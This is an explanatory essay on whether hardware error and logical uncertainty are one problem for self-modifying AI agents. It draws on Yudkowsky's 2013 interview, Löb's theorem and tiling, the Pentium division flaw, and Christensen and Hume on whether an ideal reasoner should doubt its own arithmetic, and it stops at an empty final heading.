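# Are hardware error and logical uncertainty one problem for self-modifying agents?

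## What are the two problems, and who asked whether they are the same?

Hardware error and logical uncertainty are two ways an agent that reasons by computing can be wrong or unsure about its own reasoning. A hardware error is a physical fault that makes a computer produce something other than what its program specifies. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from one's beliefs, or about what a computation will output, either because there was too little time to work it out or because no amount of reasoning would settle it. Both matter in the theory of self-modifying agents, which can change their own program or build a successor to act for them, because such an agent has to decide whether to rely on reasoning that has not happened yet and may run on a different machine.

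The number 239,427 can illustrate both problems. Someone who has not tried to factor it does not know whether it is prime, but can make a sensible guess. Roughly one in twelve numbers of that size is prime, and one in six of the odd ones, so a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of about 0.16 would be reasonable. But the digits add up to 27, which is divisible by 9, so the number is also divisible by 9 (239,427 = 9 × 26,603) and is not prime. The person's initial doubt was logical uncertainty, because the answer already followed from what they believed about arithmetic, and resolving it took no new observation of the world.

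A smaller doubt remains, which is that the addition may have gone wrong somewhere. People make such slips, and a computer with a flipped bit in its memory can too. This doubt is about the brain or chip that did the sum, and in a computer it is doubt about hardware error. Doing more arithmetic on the same suspect device is an awkward way to remove it.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use an example to distinguish logical uncertainty from ordinary ignorance. A ball enters a box through a chute, and a Rube Goldberg machine inside carries it to one of two exits. Someone who does not know which machine is inside cannot say where the ball will emerge, and standard probability theory handles that kind of uncertainty well. But the theory also assumes that anyone who knew the machine would know the exit. This assumption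 is logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent is certain of every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real reasoner can have the complete blueprint and still not know the exit, because tracing all the parts takes too long. Hardware error adds another case, in which someone has the blueprint and has traced every part correctly, but a lever sticks when the machine runs.

Probability theory is hard to apply to logical uncertainty. *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared, gives the example of the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 10 to the power 100). A credence of 0.5 that the digit is odd looks right. But only one of "odd" and "even" is consistent with mathematics, and in classical logic a false mathematical statement implies every statement, including that a bet on the digit pays a billion dollars. Since the false option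 has a credence of 0.5, the bet comes out as worth at least half a billion dollars, which nobody should pay. Hardware error doesn't create this problem, because a world in which a stray particle flips a bit in a chip is logically consistent, and the usual rules of probability apply to it.

### The interview of January 2013

The question of whether the two problems are related comes from *Yudkowsky on Logical Uncertainty*, a short conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted on 30 January 2013. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, a nonprofit that studied the theory of safe self-improving AI. The transcript is paraphrased and the interviewer is unnamed, so the exact wording is only a rough guide to what was said.

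The interviewer had heard people use one phrase, "the problem of logical uncertainty", for two different things. One was a difficulty that the researcher Benja Fallenstein had tackled: how an agent should treat logical truths that it lacks the computing power to deduce. The other the interviewer called the "neutrino problem". A Bayesian, meaning someone who holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability, should not be completely certain that 2 + 2 = 4, since a neutrino might disturb the neurons at the wrong moment and corrupt the belief. (Neutrinos hardly ever interact with anything. The particle stands for any rare physical disturbance.)

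Yudkowsky had written about this before, and in the interview he pointed to his essay *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3*. In it, he imagines finding that all the evidence around him supports 3, although he remembers the answer as 4. One explanation he would consider is a neurological fault, possibly caused by a sneeze, that had raised every remembered sum by one. The interviewer then suggested that an AI might also want to be uncertain about the purely deductive parts of a Bayes net, a model that links uncertain quantities to one another. One such part is the requirement that certain probabilities add up to one. In the transcript, Yudkowsky doesn't address this point and instead talks about machines.

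Yudkowsky saw two issues. The first, running programs on noisy processors, struck him as fairly straightforward engineering. Enough redundancy and checking reduces the chance of error almost to zero, but makes the program less efficient. A program that accepted some chance of error, and allowed for it when calculating expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), could probably run much more efficiently. The larger issue was the criterion of action, the rule for when an agent may take an action, including changing or copying itself. All of his ideas for such a rule still relied on proving things correct, on hardware whose error rate had already been made tiny; he mentioned 2⁻⁶⁴, or about one in eighteen billion billion. He doubted that this would be enough in the long run, because the AI should eventually be able to copy itself onto imperfect hardware.

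Both of these issues concern machines that make errors, so they are not the two problems in this report's title. The interviewer seems to have noticed this, and asked whether machine error was different from what Yudkowsky usually meant by logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky gave as examples the probability you assign to Peano Arithmetic's Gödel statement if you believe Peano Arithmetic, and the probability you assign to 239,427 being prime before you have checked.

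These examples involve different kinds of uncertainty. Peano Arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, with rules for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication, and proof by induction. Kurt Gödel showed how to write a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "no proof of this sentence exists in Peano Arithmetic". Provided the axioms are true of the whole numbers, they neither prove that sentence nor refute it. A faster computer can settle the question about 239,427 but not the Gödel sentence. Even a logically omniscient believer in Peano Arithmetic could remain unsure of that sentence, because neither it nor its denial follows from the axioms. "Logical uncertainty" therefore covers two conditions, lack of time and undecidability.

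Yudkowsky did not yet see much of a relation between the two problems. Logical uncertainty seemed to him fairly fundamental, especially when an agent must use uncertain beliefs about the complicated algorithms it is running to calculate the expected utility of a self-modification. The neutrino problem came from errors in the computer chip, and he thought it would arise even for a logically omniscient agent building a copy of itself on a chip that can err. He allowed that the two might turn out to be the same problem, but said this was "not obvious from what I can see".

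Yudkowsky seems to use "the second problem" in two senses in this answer. At first it plainly means logical uncertainty, which he calls "fairly fundamental". A few sentences later he says "the second problem" seems "a lot less ineffable", which makes sense only if the phrase now means chip errors. A reader who keeps the first meaning will conclude that he thought logical uncertainty was the more tractable problem, when he thought chip errors were.

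The subject also changes without either speaker remarking on it. The interviewer asks how sure a reasoner can be of its current beliefs if a neutrino may have struck it. Yudkowsky is mostly discussing a faulty chip in a copy, and whether the agent may build that copy. An agent could answer his question well, by estimating the new chip's failure rate and weighing the damage, and still have no useful answer to the interviewer's, because a neutrino might have disturbed the reasoning that produced the estimate.

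"Not yet" was an early remark, from someone who expected his own framework to change. In March 2013, Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presented an approach by Paul Christiano that brought probabilities into a field until then built on proofs. A long draft by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on self-modifying agents followed in June.

### Why self-modification raises the stakes

When a self-modifying agent misjudges a rewrite of itself, the mistake can make every later answer wrong, including the ones that would have exposed it, whereas an error in a sum usually affects only one answer.

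Yudkowsky made a version of this argument when he released the June draft, in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent that rewrites itself repeatedly should not run a substantial, independent risk of catastrophe at each rewrite. Good average performance on a set of test problems is therefore not enough to approve a new version, at least when the change is to the code that represents the agent's goals. Yudkowsky thought proof was more suitable, because it brings no comparable risk at each step if its axioms are true. But the argument depends on reliable hardware, since a proof about a program gives no protection against a chip that runs the program wrongly. Yudkowsky expected early self-modification to take place inside "the highly deterministic environment of a computer chip".

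Logical uncertainty is harder to remove when it concerns a successor. Doing the calculation removed the uncertainty about 239,427, but an agent that wants a smarter successor cannot work out what that successor would do in every case. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on this subject, explains that an agent that could predict its successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The agent therefore has to judge the successor in general terms. Soares and Fallenstein compare two military systems. Engineers could use existing methods of program verification to check that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general that has to run an entire war would be harder, because so much of a general's value lies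 in clever strategies that nobody expected.

With hardware, the extra difficulty is that each copy is another physical object, which may have fewer safeguards than the machine on which the agent planned. Reading the program won't reveal whether it does. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of puzzles facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, says that an AI may know its source code perfectly but "can't perfectly know the hardware it is running on".

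### Self-trust, a third problem

Much of the literature on self-modifying agents is about whether an agent can justify trusting reasoning of its own kind, which is a different problem from both hardware error and logical uncertainty. People confuse it with logical uncertainty because Gödel's work comes up in both, and with hardware error because both lead to the thought "I might be wrong".

A proof in Peano Arithmetic is a finite list of lines, each of them an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by a fixed rule. Such lists can be coded as numbers, so "a proof of S exists" is a statement about numbers, which Peano Arithmetic can express and sometimes prove. Logicians write it □S. Peano Arithmetic can prove □S → S, that is, "if S has a proof, then S is true", only for sentences S that it already proves. This follows from Löb's theorem, from 1955, which applies to any sufficiently strong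 consistent theory.

The sentence "239,427 is prime" is an example. If Peano Arithmetic could prove that this sentence is true if it has a proof, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 239,427 is prime. But it proves that 239,427 = 9 × 26,603, so it would contradict itself. Peano Arithmetic therefore cannot prove the conditional if it is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem explains why. Since 239,427 is not prime, the conditional amounts to the claim that Peano Arithmetic has no proof that it is. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so this claim is equivalent to saying that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic cannot prove if it is consistent.

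The argument for Löb's theorem itself is short:

1. By a standard method of self-reference, Peano Arithmetic has a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then S".
2. Suppose L has a proof. Then "if L has a proof, then S" has a proof as well. Peano Arithmetic can also verify the proof of L, and so prove that L has a proof. Together these yield a proof of S. All of this reasoning fits inside Peano Arithmetic, which therefore proves "if L has a proof, then S has a proof".
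3. Now add the assumption that Peano Arithmetic proves "if S has a proof, then S". Chained to the previous step, this gives "if L has a proof, then S".
4. But that is just what L amounts to. So Peano Arithmetic has proved L, and it can prove that it has.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give S.

Suppose an agent reasons from these axioms. Its goal is never to announce a false statement about numbers, and its criterion of action lets it announce only what it has proved in Peano Arithmetic. It is considering a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It can prove that the successor will announce a statement only if that statement has a proof. To approve the successor, it must also prove that if the statement has a proof, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only for statements it can already prove. For example, it cannot prove that its successor will never announce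 that 239,427 is prime, although it already has the number's factorisation.

The Löbian obstacle is that a proof-based agent cannot prove in general that a successor using the same logic reasons soundly. This makes tiling difficult, which is Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's word for an agent approving successors that share its design and goals, generation after generation. The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, since a stronger theory can often prove a weaker one sound, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Keeping the same axioms does not avoid the problem. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, observes that a machine about to rewrite itself cannot affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already has, let alone the reasoning it will have afterwards. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways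 round the obstacle, though they regarded the puzzle as only partly solved. As Weaver describes them, they built infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

An agent with a perfect machine and unlimited time, which knew every consequence of the Peano axioms, would still lack the step it needs, so neither slow computation nor faulty chips cause this obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives separate support by showing that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which most models of agency in game theory and philosophy build, become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs. Those logics already assume that the agent knows every consequence of what it knows. Logical omniscience would therefore settle the doubt about 239,427 without removing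 the obstacle.

Löb's theorem also still applies when computing is limited. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates a version for proofs of limited length that Andrew Critch published in 2019. In this setting, the theorem can help programs cooperate. Two copies of a program each look for a proof, up to some length, that the other will cooperate. If the limit is high enough, both find one and cooperate.

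Work on self-trust also tends to set hardware aside by stipulation. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They ask which descriptions of an agent tile in this sense, and a footnote excludes hardware specifics from these descriptions, provided the hardware adequately guarantees that it will run the software faithfully. Even with that guarantee, tiling remains difficult. The difficulty differs from the one Löb's theorem creates because their agents reason with probabilities, and how much of the Löbian obstacle remains for such agents is disputed.

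Self-trust and logical uncertainty overlap in one of Yudkowsky's examples, the Gödel sentence of Peano Arithmetic. Peano Arithmetic proves that this sentence is equivalent to the statement that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. An agent that reasons with Peano Arithmetic and assigns a credence to the sentence is therefore assigning a credence to the consistency of its own axioms, which is a large part of what it wanted to know about its successor. The primality of 239,427 has no such connection to self-trust. Whether it seems natural to merge the two problems therefore depends on which example one has in mind.

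### Three senses of "the same problem"

Yudkowsky did not explain what it would take for hardware error and logical uncertainty to "end up being the same problem". He could have meant at least three things.

Hardware error and logical uncertainty might be one problem in the sense that they have the same cause, so that whatever removed one would remove the other. The best candidate for that cause is that the agent is a physical thing inside the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* traces logical uncertainty to this, since an agent smaller than its world cannot hold all the consequences of its beliefs. An agent made of ordinary parts can also break. The survey describes its topics as "different subproblems of the same unified concept". But the connection is loose, because being small and being breakable are different properties. Yudkowsky argues against a shared cause when he remarks that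 chip errors would trouble even a logically omniscient agent.

Or the two problems might have the same formal description, with one piece of mathematics covering both. This looks promising in the case of 239,427. If an agent starts with a credence of 0.16 that the number is prime, and one check in a thousand gives the wrong answer, then a result of "not prime" lowers the credence to about one in five thousand by the ordinary rules of probability. The starting credence came from not having done the mathematics, and the error rate from the unreliability of whoever did it, but the same formula handles both. It is much less clear whether this still works when the agent also doubts the machinery that applies the formula.

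The remaining sense in which they could be one problem is practical, since the same remedy might protect against both. That could satisfy an engineer even if the causes had nothing in common. Requiring a second signature on a cheque, for example, protects against both fraud and bad arithmetic. The criterion of action that Yudkowsky hoped for would be such a remedy if it let an agent weigh, in one decision, the chance that a copy's chip will fail and the chance that the agent has misjudged the copy's program.

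## Can either problem occur without the other?

Yudkowsky's remark that chip errors would trouble even a logically omniscient agent is half of an argument that hardware error and logical uncertainty are separate problems. The other half, which does not appear in MIRI's transcript, is that logical uncertainty would trouble an agent whose chip never erred. The whole argument runs:

1. An agent that knows every consequence of its beliefs can still be unsure whether a fallible chip will run its copy correctly.
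2. An agent on a perfect chip can still be unsure what follows from its beliefs, because it has not had time to work it out.
3. If the two problems had the same cause, whatever removed one would remove the other.
4. Omniscience would remove the ignorance and leave the chip errors, and a perfect chip would do the reverse. So the two problems do not have the same cause.

The third premise can support only the conclusion that no single cause lies behind every case of both problems. Some cases may still share a cause, or one problem may sometimes cause the other. Coughs and fevers, for example, each occur alone, yet flu can cause both.

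A different objection to the first two premises is that nothing real fits them. No chip is perfect, and no physical machine could be logically omniscient, since even a few axioms have infinitely many consequences. But the first premise needs much less than omniscience. Someone who has correctly worked out that 239,427 = 9 × 26,603 knows the one consequence that matters here and can still wonder whether a particular chip will get it right.

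An abstract machine is enough to support the second premise, that logical uncertainty can occur without hardware error. In his essay on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) distinguished "errors of functioning", caused by a mechanical or electrical fault, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine working as designed outputs a false statement. He wrote that philosophers usually discuss abstract machines, which cannot make errors of functioning because they are mathematical fictions. But an abstract machine that has run for only a thousand steps has not reached an answer that takes a million. Turing also said that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect of them. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

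### Four cases

Suppose an agent sorts numbers into primes and non-primes, using a test it knows to be correct. It plans to install a copy of itself on a second chip, and it wants to know whether the copy will report "prime" when given 239,427. Suppose also that a fallible chip gives the wrong answer once in a thousand runs, and that the agent's own chip is working for now.

| The agent | The copy's chip | What the agent is unsure of | Credence that the copy reports "prime" |
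|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Perfect | Nothing about this run | 0 |
| Omniscient | Fallible | Whether the chip will err | 0.001 |
| Not omniscient | Perfect | Whether the number is prime | 0.16 |
| Not omniscient | Fallible | Both | About 0.161 |

The last figure adds the probabilities of two ways of getting the report "prime". Either the number is prime and the chip works (0.16 × 0.999), or the number is not prime and the chip errs (0.84 × 0.001). The sum, 0.1607, doesn't show how much comes from each source, but the difference matters when the agent tries to reduce it. If the agent does the factoring, its credence falls to 0.001 and stays there however long it thinks. If it buys a perfect chip instead, its credence falls only to 0.16.

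An omniscient agent with a perfect chip could still be unsure whether the Gödel sentence of its own axioms is true.

*Logical Induction*, a paper on assigning credences to mathematical statements, draws the same contrast with a coin and a digit of pi. Someone's credence that a fair coin landed heads stays at one half until they see the coin, however long they think about it, but thinking long enough about whether a remote digit of pi is 7 can move their credence from about 10% to nearly 0 or nearly 100% without any new observation. The doubt about the copy's chip is like doubt about the coin, and the doubt about 239,427 is like doubt about the digit.

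However, this test depends on what the agent already knows. Suppose physics were deterministic and the agent knew the exact state of the chip and of every particle heading towards it. Its beliefs would then imply whether the chip will err on the next run. A logically omniscient agent would know the answer, while an ordinary one would be logically uncertain about it. So the first premise assumes that the agent lacks information about the chip. That assumption is safe, since no agent could collect so much information, but it means that the logically omniscient agent's doubt comes from missing facts about the world, not from anything special about computation.

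### When the agent's own chip may be faulty

The table describes a builder examining a copy, and the builder's own reasoning is assumed to be sound. But the neutrino in the interviewer's example could cause an error in the reasoner itself.

Suppose the chip that errs once in a thousand runs is the agent's own. The agent has concluded that 239,427 is not prime. If a flipped bit had led it to the opposite conclusion, its memory would now hold "prime", possibly with the same confidence. The agent can check its work, but the check runs on the same chip. An agent that believes it is omniscient cannot tell by introspection whether it is right or whether a fault has left it wrong about something and just as sure.

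This undermines the table's separation of the two problems. Omniscience and the state of the chip could vary independently there because they belonged to different machines. On a single machine they can't, because a fault that corrupts one of the agent's conclusions also ends its omniscience. The second row then describes an agent that has, by luck, avoided such a fault so far. An agent that doesn't know which row it is in can't use the table to tell its doubts about hardware from its doubts about logic.

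The eighteenth-century philosopher Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, found people in much the same position. In mathematics "the rules are certain and infallible", he wrote, but the people who apply them are not. He proposed to treat reason as a cause whose natural effect is truth, and which other causes can interrupt. Even an expert mathematician's trust in a new proof is therefore a matter of probability, and it grows each time he goes over the proof and again when his friends approve of it. (Hume went on to argue that doubts about one's own judgement, followed consistently, would wear every belief down to nothing. Whether a perfect reasoner should have such doubts at all is a separate question.)

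Hume's mathematician, however, doubts a proof he has already found. Someone who has not started on 239,427 has done no arithmetic, so their doubt cannot come from a slip in it. This is logical uncertainty to which faulty equipment cannot contribute, and the inside view does not apply to it.

The two problems have different causes even when the agent can't tell them apart, just as heartburn and a heart attack are different conditions even when they feel alike to the patient. If an agent lacks the right answer because of a flipped bit, it would have had that answer if the chip had run the program exactly, whereas an agent that ran out of time would still lack it. Someone outside the agent can often find out which happened by running the same program on a second machine.

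So the objection defeats one use of the separation argument, which is to reassure an agent that its logical beliefs are safe and only its copies are at risk. It does not show that the two problems have the same cause, but it does explain why they are easy to confuse. An agent that distrusts its chip and an agent that has not done the sum both end up with a credence below 1 in a statement of arithmetic. Their doubts belong together when classified by subject, but not when classified by origin.

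### Software bugs

Some errors are hard to classify as hardware error or logical uncertainty, even for an outside observer. Suppose the agent's primality test should try every divisor up to and including the number's square root, but a typo makes it stop just short of the root. The test will report that 25 is prime because it never tries 5.

A bug that makes a program report that 25 is prime is not a hardware error by the definition used here, because the chip is doing exactly what the program specifies. A perfect chip would give the same answer every time, even though the machine looks broken to a user. An omniscient agent that had read the program would know the answer in advance, and an ordinary agent could discover it by thinking. Doubt about whether a program contains such a bug is therefore logical uncertainty, provided the agent knows precisely what the program is supposed to do.

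That proviso can fail. *Miscomputation in software* (2017), written as a classroom dialogue, distinguishes slips, where the programmer had the right idea but typed it wrongly, from mistakes, where the programmer reasoned wrongly about what the program should do. One speaker objects that much interesting software cannot have a clear specification, and the class cannot agree whether an odd result from Google Translate counts as an error. Neither more thinking nor a better chip would settle such a case, because the doubt is about what somebody wanted.

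### The Pentium division fault

The Pentium processor that Intel released in 1993 is a harder case, because its hardware was flawed even though no part of it had failed. In 1994 Professor Nicely, a number theorist, noticed that his computer was getting some divisions wrong. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) recounts that three different Pentiums gave the same wrong value for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while his older computers gave the right one. Only about one random division in nine billion went wrong, but the same divisions went wrong every time.

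The chip did long division in base 4. At each step it looked up the next digit of the answer in a table, using the first few bits of the divisor and of the current remainder. It subtracted that digit times the divisor from the remainder, multiplied the result by four, and repeated. The digits ran from −2 to 2, so a later negative digit could make up for one that was slightly too large. This works only if the remainder never exceeds 8/3 of the divisor. When the remainder is just under that limit, the right digit is 2. Subtracting twice the divisor leaves about 2/3 of the divisor, and multiplying by four brings the remainder back to just under 8/3. But five of the table's 2,048 cells held 0 instead of 2. When the chip used one of them, it subtracted nothing, and the next remainder was roughly ten times the divisor. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) shows that the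 method cannot recover from this.

Accounts differ on how the cells came to be wrong. Intel said that a script had dropped some entries while transferring the table to the chip's design, which would make the error a slip. *Intel's $475 million error* reconstructs the table from the pattern of transistors under a microscope and finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. The 16 are where they would be if someone had used the wrong formula for the edge of the region that a division can reach. This seems hard to reconcile with a copying error and points to a mistake in mathematics. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel chip, said that engineers had shrunk the table because of a faulty proof. The 2024 analysis rejects this, partly because the table had unused rows and partly because the earlier chip from which Colwell thought the table came did not have one.

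Edelman compares the flaw in Intel's division table to the "bug" in the first public draft of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He also quotes a remark that anyone who believes certain cells to be unreachable will never try to test them. On this reading, the fault began as a false belief about what followed from the division method, which Intel then built into the chip. A logically omniscient designer would not have made the error, but a more reliable factory would still have reproduced it. The designers were presumably sure of their table, so this was not logical uncertainty in the strict sense, though it came from the same lack of logical omniscience.

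Engineers' categories don't settle where the Pentium flaw belongs. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) separates natural faults, such as wear, production defects and cosmic rays, from human-made ones, which include design flaws in processors. It also classes all faults that affect hardware as physical, so the Pentium flaw is both human-made and physical.

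For an agent running on the chip, the answer depends on what the agent knows. If it has only the manual, which specifies correct division, it cannot deduce the flaw from the manual, and repeating the division gives the same wrong answer. An agent that has the actual table can deduce which divisions will fail, and any remaining doubt about them is logical.

Some errors caused by human design flaws can't be predicted from a chip's logic alone. A layout flaw made some of Intel's earlier 386 processors multiply wrongly at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed. An agent with a complete diagram of the 386's logic could not have deduced when a chip would fail without measuring those conditions.

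### Whose specification?

The Pentium fault counts as a fault only because the chip was supposed to divide. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) sets out the philosopher Saul Kripke's general version of this point. A machine malfunctions only when considered as an implementation of some program, so malfunctioning is not a physical property like weight. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product for all numbers below some enormous limit and zero beyond it. Nothing a calculator has ever done shows that it multiplies rather than nultiplies. Similarly, the flawed Pentium perfectly implemented the function that its table defined. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) describes the resulting circle, in which one has to set a machine's breakdowns aside to say which function it computes, but has to know which function it computes to recognise a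 breakdown.

A looser specification can also make an error disappear. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of computing that tolerates mistakes, calls a fault "masked" if the final output still satisfies the specification. The Pentium's errors usually appeared in the ninth or tenth decimal digit, so a program that needed only four digits would normally have masked them.

Even if every faulty machine is a sound machine for some other function, a mistake about which function the machine computes is not logical uncertainty. An agent that expects its chip to multiply, when the chip computes some other function, is wrong about a physical object, and no deduction from the multiplication program will correct that mistake. Once someone fixes a specification, what it implies and whether the machine meets it are separate questions. Changing the specification moves particular errors from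 one question to the other without merging the questions.

The specification for a copy is normally the agent's own program, although self-modification can make even this ambiguous. Suppose a stray particle flips a bit in the stored program before the copy first runs. This is a hardware error if the specification is the program the agent wrote, but if it is the program now in memory, the copy's chip is working perfectly and the copy has a software bug that a careful reader of the code could find.

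Hardware error and logical uncertainty have different causes, but each can produce the other. A mathematical mistake at Intel, which perfect logical knowledge would have prevented, made the Pentium in Nicely's computer give a wrong answer. That knowledge would not stop a particle from striking a chip, and the strike can flip a bit and destroy a conclusion that an agent had correctly reached.

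## Should a perfect reasoner doubt its own arithmetic?

An agent that has just worked out that 239,427 is not prime has some reason not to be completely certain, because its chip may have erred. Standard probability theory forbids this doubt. One of its axioms gives every logical truth a credence of exactly 1, and applying the theory to arithmetic means treating truths about numbers the same way. The agent violates this axiom whether its credence that the number is not prime is about 0.84, because it has had no time to factor the number, or, say, 0.999, because it has factored the number but worries about its chip. So a single repair to probability theory might allow for both hardware error and logical uncertainty, even though the separation argument shows that they have different causes.

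Yudkowsky sided with the worried agent in a 2008 essay, *Infinite Certainty*. Someone who is 99.99% confident that 2 + 2 = 4, he wrote, is claiming to be able to make 10,000 separate statements with the same confidence and be wrong about once. He thought a person might just manage this with statements as simple as 2 + 2 = 4, but would make more than one mistake in 10,000 statements like "53 is a prime number". By this test, someone with a credence of 1 is claiming to be able to make such statements forever without a mistake. The test is a little imprecise because the result depends on which statements are chosen, but no list that a fallible reasoner could finish would justify a credence of exactly 1.

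A defender of the axiom can accept all this. On the usual view, probability theory describes how an ideal agent would reason, and we should expect people and chips to fall short of that. The harder question is whether an agent that never makes a mistake should be certain of its arithmetic.

### Christensen's argument

The philosopher David Christensen argued that it should not. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy’s Law Apply in Epistemology?*, imagines an ideal agent who reasons perfectly but does not know everything. The core of the argument is short:

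1. The ideal agent knows only what her evidence tells her about the world.
2. Whether her mind worked properly on a given occasion is a fact about the world, so her evidence about it can be incomplete or misleading.
3. Suppose she has proved a theorem, T. She should give at least a little credence to the claim that she believes T falsely because of a mistake in her thinking. Christensen calls this claim M.
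4. If M is true, T is false. So her credence that T is false must be at least as high as her credence in M.
5. Her credence in T is therefore below 1, although T is a logical truth and her proof of it is flawless.

The obvious way to resist step 3 is to run the argument backwards. Her proof of T is also a proof that M is false, so if she is certain of T, she can be certain that she has not gone wrong. Christensen replies with an example. Someone proves a theorem after having coffee with a friend, and checks the proof several times with sweaty palms. A trusted colleague then reports that the friend has been slipping people a drug that makes 99% of them prone to errors of reasoning. Those affected notice nothing wrong, except that most of them get unusually sweaty palms. The backwards argument would justify dismissing this report as easily as a vague worry, but Christensen thinks dismissing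 it would plainly be irrational, even for someone among the immune 1%.

Philosophers call the colleague's report higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's reasoning is rather than about the question itself. Like the interviewer's neutrino, the drug is a physical cause that corrupts a deduction without leaving a trace the reasoner can find.

A spotless record would not show an ideal agent that she is ideal, because she could think perfectly until this afternoon and then slip. A feeling of lucidity would not show it either, since some impairments can't be felt. Christensen also considers an agent who is only moderately confident of her skill at recognising theorems, yet certain of each of 10,000 theorems that she has proved. She would have to believe that none of the 10,000 was false. If she thought each proof had one chance in a thousand of leading her astray, the chance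 of such a run would be about one in 22,000. She can't use the run as evidence that she is better than she thought, because her only ground for counting each theorem as a success is the reasoning in question. Christensen compares this to a driver who judges the fuel level only by the gauge, then concludes that the gauge is accurate because its reading matches that level.

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel argued that an ideal agent must be certain of her own coherence, since otherwise she would accept a bet that she is sure to lose. If she is coherent but not quite certain of it, she will agree to pay if she is coherent, provided she receives enough if she is not, and she loses because she is in fact coherent. Christensen replies that logic alone does not guarantee this loss. It depends on the fact that she is coherent, which the bookmaker knows and she does not, and losing to someone with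 better information does not show that she is irrational.

Doubt about T also disturbs credences in ordinary claims. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.30 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.01 that T is false. Since T cannot be false, the claim "either T is false or it will rain tomorrow" is logically equivalent to "it will rain tomorrow" and should get 0.30. But the probabilities of incompatible claims add up, and the falsity of a logical truth is incompatible with everything, so the claim should also get 0.31. The bet on the googolth digit of pi went wrong for much the same reason.

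Christensen concludes that an agent with limited evidence can't meet three ideals at once: her credences should respect logic, they should fit her evidence about the world, and her confidence in a conclusion should reflect her opinion of the reasoning behind it. She can be certain of T only by ignoring the possibility of a mistake, but anything less than certainty violates logic. The "Murphy's Law" of the title is that if something could have gone wrong with her belief, something has. Christensen still counts coherence as an ideal, but one that an agent must weigh against others, as scientists weigh a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data.

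This gives the agent short of time and the agent worried about her mind the same formal defect. The first agent would do better to reach a credence of 1, as the axiom requires, and more computing would get it there. The second could reach 1 immediately by dismissing her worry, but Christensen thinks this would make her beliefs worse. A theory that covered both agents would have to let calculation raise a credence towards 1 while letting doubts about the reasoner keep it below 1.

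### Does the doubt ever stop?

If an agent should allow for errors in its arithmetic, it should presumably allow for errors in that allowance too. Hume made this point in the *Treatise* with the example of a mathematician and his proof. The mathematician estimates how far he can trust his faculties, but must then allow for having used the same faculties to make the estimate. This introduces a new doubt, which according to Hume lowers his confidence further even if the estimate was favourable. The new estimate needs the same correction, and so on without end. Hume argued that nothing finite can survive an infinite series of reductions, so in the end no belief would be left.

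That depends on how quickly the doubts shrink. Suppose the agent starts out certain, and each new doubt multiplies its confidence by one minus the size of the doubt.

| Doubt at each level | Confidence after 10 levels | After 100 levels | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0 |
| 1%, then half the previous doubt each time | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 0.971 | 0.949 | 0 |

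Some confidence survives whenever the doubts have a finite sum and none of them is total, so an infinite series of reductions is not enough to establish Hume's conclusion. In the last row, the doubts keep shrinking but their sum grows without limit, so confidence goes to zero, though it takes around 10³⁰ levels to fall by half.

Multiplying in this way is also the wrong calculation, because it gives the probability that nothing went wrong at any level. The agent wants to know whether its conclusion is true, and a conclusion can be true even if the reasoning behind it failed. If the reasoning about 239,427 was worthless, the agent should return to the credence it had before calculating, which was 0.84 that the number is not prime. If its credence moves 1% of the remaining way back to 0.84 at each level, it is about 0.90 after 100 levels. It never falls below 0.84, however many levels there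 are, because doubting the calculation can only remove the confidence that the calculation added.

Even this may overstate how much confidence the agent should lose. Suppose it estimates its reliability at 0.99, then considers that the true figure is equally likely to be 0.98 or 1.00. The average is still 0.99, so its credence should not change. Estimates can err in either direction, so Hume was wrong to assume that every new doubt must lower confidence. An agent can therefore doubt its arithmetic a little without lowering its credence further, unless it has reason to think its estimates are too high.

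Hume thought that people escape this chain of doubts because of how their minds work. The chain soon becomes too strained to have any effect, and nature compels us to "judge as well as to breathe and feel".

### Standing by a correct calculation

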